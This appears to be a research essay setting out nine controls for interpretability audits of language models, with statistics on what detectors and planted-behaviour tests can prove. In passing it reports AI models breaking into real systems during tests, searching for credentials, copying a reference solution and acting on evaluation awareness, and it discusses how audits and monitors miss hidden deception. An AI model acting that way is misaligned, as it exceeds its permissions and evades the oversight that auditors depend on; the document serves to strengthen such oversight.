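Outside review of such arguments can be limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they didn't independently test the experiments behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

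A search can also miss cases that lie outside the data it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The scan found three, but it had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and one of those contained a fourth. The scan covered text rather than activations, but an interpretability audit that covers only some layers or tokens can miss cases in the same way.

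An audit that reports no effect should also state how large an effect its test could have missed. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether models do better on the public versions of benchmark questions, is a good example. It found no clear advantage in any of five models, but the largest estimate was 3.3 percentage points, give or take 3.6, so an advantage of almost seven points was still possible.

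### Nine controls in order

The table lists the controls in the order an auditor could run them. An auditor would use the first seven to develop the method on null models and planted cases, then freeze the analysis and apply it to the model under audit. The last column shows which support comes from language models and which comes from analogy with other sciences.

| Control | Error it catches | Main cost | Support |
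|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the measurement | Evidence for one claim used to support another | Little, but it may narrow the claim | Evidence from language models |
| 2. Report results with and without special and extreme-norm tokens | A few tokens that dominate the score | Another pass over saved activations | Evidence from language models |
| 3. Use comparable units and measured effects | Differences of scale, and attributions that misstate effects | Extra runs | Evidence from language models |
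| 4. Run matched null models | Structure that the method finds anywhere | Repeating the whole analysis, often 20 times or more | Evidence from language models |
| 5. Select on held-out data | The best of many chance results | Fewer examples for training | Evidence from language models |
| 6. Recover planted signals | Structure that the method misses | Training models with known behaviours | Evidence that methods miss planted signals, but only an assumption that natural ones are similar |
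| 7. Repeat the planted test after each correction | Corrections that delete real structure | One more run per correction | Mainly analogy with physics and neuroimaging |
| 8. Fix the analysis in advance, or blind it | Choices that drift towards the expected answer | Planning time and less flexibility | Mainly analogy with physics |
| 9. Repeat with another seed and method | Results specific to one training run or tool | Training a second tool | Evidence for seeds, weaker evidence for methods |

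### Stating the claim

An auditor should write down the claim, the quantity the tool measures and the model version. The version matters because Anthropic ran several of the experiments above on versions that differed from the released model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that interpretability findings come from particular models and don't certify a model's overall safety.

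Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or falsify.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the interpretability pipeline in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card gave 43% of audit transcripts a high score for evaluation awareness. A high score is defined to mean that the model's awareness shaped a substantive choice. That is a causal claim, but the scores come from a judge model that rates each transcript after an investigation with interpretability tools. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. An auditor with only these scores should claim only that signs of awareness appeared near the model's choices, and should use steering or changed prompts to test whether the awareness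 caused those choices.

The auditor should also ask whether the claim needs activations at all. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for internal safety signals, recommends four checks:

- whether the model's output already gives the answer
- whether a classifier that sees only the input does as well as the probe
- whether the signal remains when nobody has asked the model for a verdict
- whether it works at the attack rate and intervention budget of the planned use

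The input classifier would be a good addition to tests of evaluation awareness. Many audit scenarios look artificial to human readers, so a classifier might identify them from the text alone.

### Tokens and units

Auditors should compute each result on all tokens, then without special tokens, then without tokens whose vectors are unusually long. They need both exclusions because massive activations sometimes occur on ordinary words.

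A large change shows which tokens the claim depends on. It doesn't prove that the original result was an artifact, because template tokens can carry real information.

In Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from each transcript and used each probe's highest score, so a single unusual token could determine the result. Anthropic compared these scores with those from deployment transcripts, which helps if unusual tokens are equally common in both sets. Recording which token gave the highest score would take almost no extra work and would show whether the same few kinds of token repeatedly produced the highest scores.

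Auditors should express steering strength as a fraction of activation length and test several strengths in both directions. In Mythos Preview, steering away from an "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model less likely to search for passwords and other credentials. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced this searching, because the model began to refuse the task. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. An experiment at a single strength could therefore support opposite conclusions about what a feature does, depending on the strength chosen.

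An auditor checking a claim about a component's effect should remove or replace the component and measure the change, because direct logit attribution was off by an average of 49% in GPT-2 Small.

### Null models and scarce examples

A null model should lack the specific thing the claim is about. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect changes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The changes were about 16 standard deviations outside the normal variation between training runs with different seeds. The researchers then replaced the SAE's learned directions with random ones and got a similarly strong result, although on a different similarity measure. Neither version detected a change after reinforcement learning.

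The detector works, but the result isn't evidence that the SAE's features capture what fine-tuning changed. An auditor could still use the detector to check whether someone had fine-tuned a model, and could skip training an SAE.

Held-out selection is harder when real examples of misbehaviour are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from as few as one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. They didn't hold out a validation set, because a developer with so few real cases couldn't spare any. Instead, they fixed most settings and used one layer per model.

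Tyagi and Heimersheim found that doubling the positive examples with spam messages written by a language model improved their probes about as much as doubling them with real messages. Using synthetic messages to multiply the positive examples by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the synthetic messages' writing style. Auditors with few real cases should train partly on synthetic examples and save real ones for the final test.

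### Planted signals and corrections

A planted test should resemble the final audit as closely as possible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the kind of verbalizer that Anthropic uses did better than those with other tools. This tests the whole investigation, whereas a probe's accuracy on labelled prompts tests only one step.

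*The Model Organism Lottery* found that detection depends heavily on how a behaviour was planted, so an auditor should plant several behaviours in several ways, including some that are weak or rare.

The auditor should then repeat the planted-behaviour test after each correction, such as removing the first token, the dominant direction or a suspected confound. If the method finds a planted behaviour before the correction but not after it, the correction can hide real behaviours too. Removing the dominant direction barely affected Delisle and Tan's topic and sentiment classifiers, but that is weak evidence about how it would affect the detection of a concealed goal. The case for this control comes mostly from LIGO's safety injections and from neuroimaging.

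### Fixing the analysis and repeating it

Once the method works on test cases, the auditor should fix the layers, tokens, thresholds and scoring rules before looking at results for the model under audit. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks, shows that this is practical in AI safety research. The researchers wrote down every analysis and its decision rule, froze their scripts, and recorded each later change before computing the results it affected. They also listed predictions that failed, including one that an effect would appear in at most 7 of 14 models, when it appeared in 13.

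The argument for fixing the analysis in advance, and for blinding, is that auditors are probably tempted, as physicists are, to stop checking once they reach the answer they expect. This doesn't show that fixing the analysis makes interpretability results more accurate.

Repeating an SAE analysis with another seed is worthwhile because the most important features often fail to recur. Using a second method gives a broader check, but the comparison can be hard to interpret. For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with probes, a verbalizer and follow-up questions to the model, and the results correlated only weakly. Anthropic suggests the methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or may be noisy or flawed.

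Agreement among evaluators can also mislead. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that when most evaluators belong to the same model family, they may agree because they share assumptions. This concern applies to the verbalizer because it starts as a copy of the model it describes, and another Claude model often judges its descriptions. People could label a random sample of the same transcripts as a more independent check.

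### What a perfect score on planted cases proves

Suppose a detector finds all 20 of 20 planted cases. If its true sensitivity is s, the chance of a perfect score is s²⁰. The 95% lower bound is the sensitivity at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

s = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

The result is therefore consistent with a detector that misses about one case in seven. With 19 out of 20, the lower bound falls to 78%. The detector would have to find 59 out of 59 cases to show a sensitivity of at least 95%, and 299 out of 299 to show at least 99%.

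The cases also have to be independent. Twenty prompts that reveal the same planted behaviour in the same model are closer to one case than to 20. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Even if those four were independent, finding all of them would give a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 47% on the scan's detection rate. The evidence is weaker than that because all four incidents came from tests by the same outside partner and Anthropic knew about them before the scan.

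The meaning of an alarm depends on how common true cases are. If b is the share of cases that are true and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose an auditor scans 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which show the dangerous behaviour, using a detector with 86% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector flags 86 of the true cases and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

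Even a detector that caught every true case would raise the share of alarms that are true only to 9%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 46%, but to show that the rate is that low, the auditor would need to test about 3,000 known negatives without a false alarm. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, like the one Tyagi and Heimersheim used, about 99% of the original detector's alarms would be true. A balanced test can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will perform in use.

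Auditors can still use a detector with many false alarms if they check what it flags. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude then reviewed them.

Suppose an auditor wants to claim that a model lacks a hidden behaviour, and initially puts the chance that it has one at 10%. If a detector with 86% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1.5%. This assumes that the planted cases used to measure sensitivity resemble real ones. If the real behaviour is harder to find and sensitivity is only 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. Planting more cases of the same kind makes the 86% more precise but doesn't test whether they resemble real ones.

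An auditor can do these calculations before starting the audit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a limit on how much confidence a benchmark can justify when it finds no failures. It argues that interpretability findings need a similar limit, but that researchers would first have to model how interpretability evidence arises.

### Objections to stricter audits

The most immediate problem is time. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it made that model available in its internal agent tools. Nobody could build null models, planted behaviours and a second set of SAEs from scratch in a day. METR (2026) had longer, with ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to assess how well it could do AI research.

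Developers can do much of this work earlier, on previous versions of the model. They can run the least compute-intensive controls within a day, since neutral steering vectors, shuffled labels and different token exclusions don't require a new language model. The final model still needs its own checks, because results from an earlier version may not carry over. If there isn't time for a control, the auditor can make a narrower claim, such as "the probe flagged none of these transcripts", which needs much less evidence than "the model isn't deceptive".

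Strict controls could also hide real danger. If an auditor accepts a warning only when it beats every null model at p < 0.05, a real but weak signal of deception may fail the test, and the auditor may leave it out of the report. A poorly chosen null, such as one dominated by a single massive channel, makes this more likely.

A weak warning can justify more investigation, but an auditor should require much stronger evidence before reporting that a behaviour is absent. When a warning fails a control, the report should still include it but label it unconfirmed.

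Exploratory work doesn't need all these controls. During the training of Mythos 5, a probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model had copied from a reference solution. The probe was useful there even if it didn't measure boredom accurately, because researchers could read the transcript and see what had happened. They would need controls to claim that the model was bored or that the probe catches most cases of cheating.

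The pragmatic view that a method only needs to be useful on a task is convincing when the test closely matches the intended use and people can check the answers. It is less convincing when conditions can change. For example, a probe that relies on prompt length may work well until attackers write shorter prompts. The view is least convincing for hidden deception, because usefulness can only be measured against confirmed cases. Developers have few of those, so they have to rely mostly on planted ones, and a good score on these is informative only to the extent that planted deception resembles real deception.
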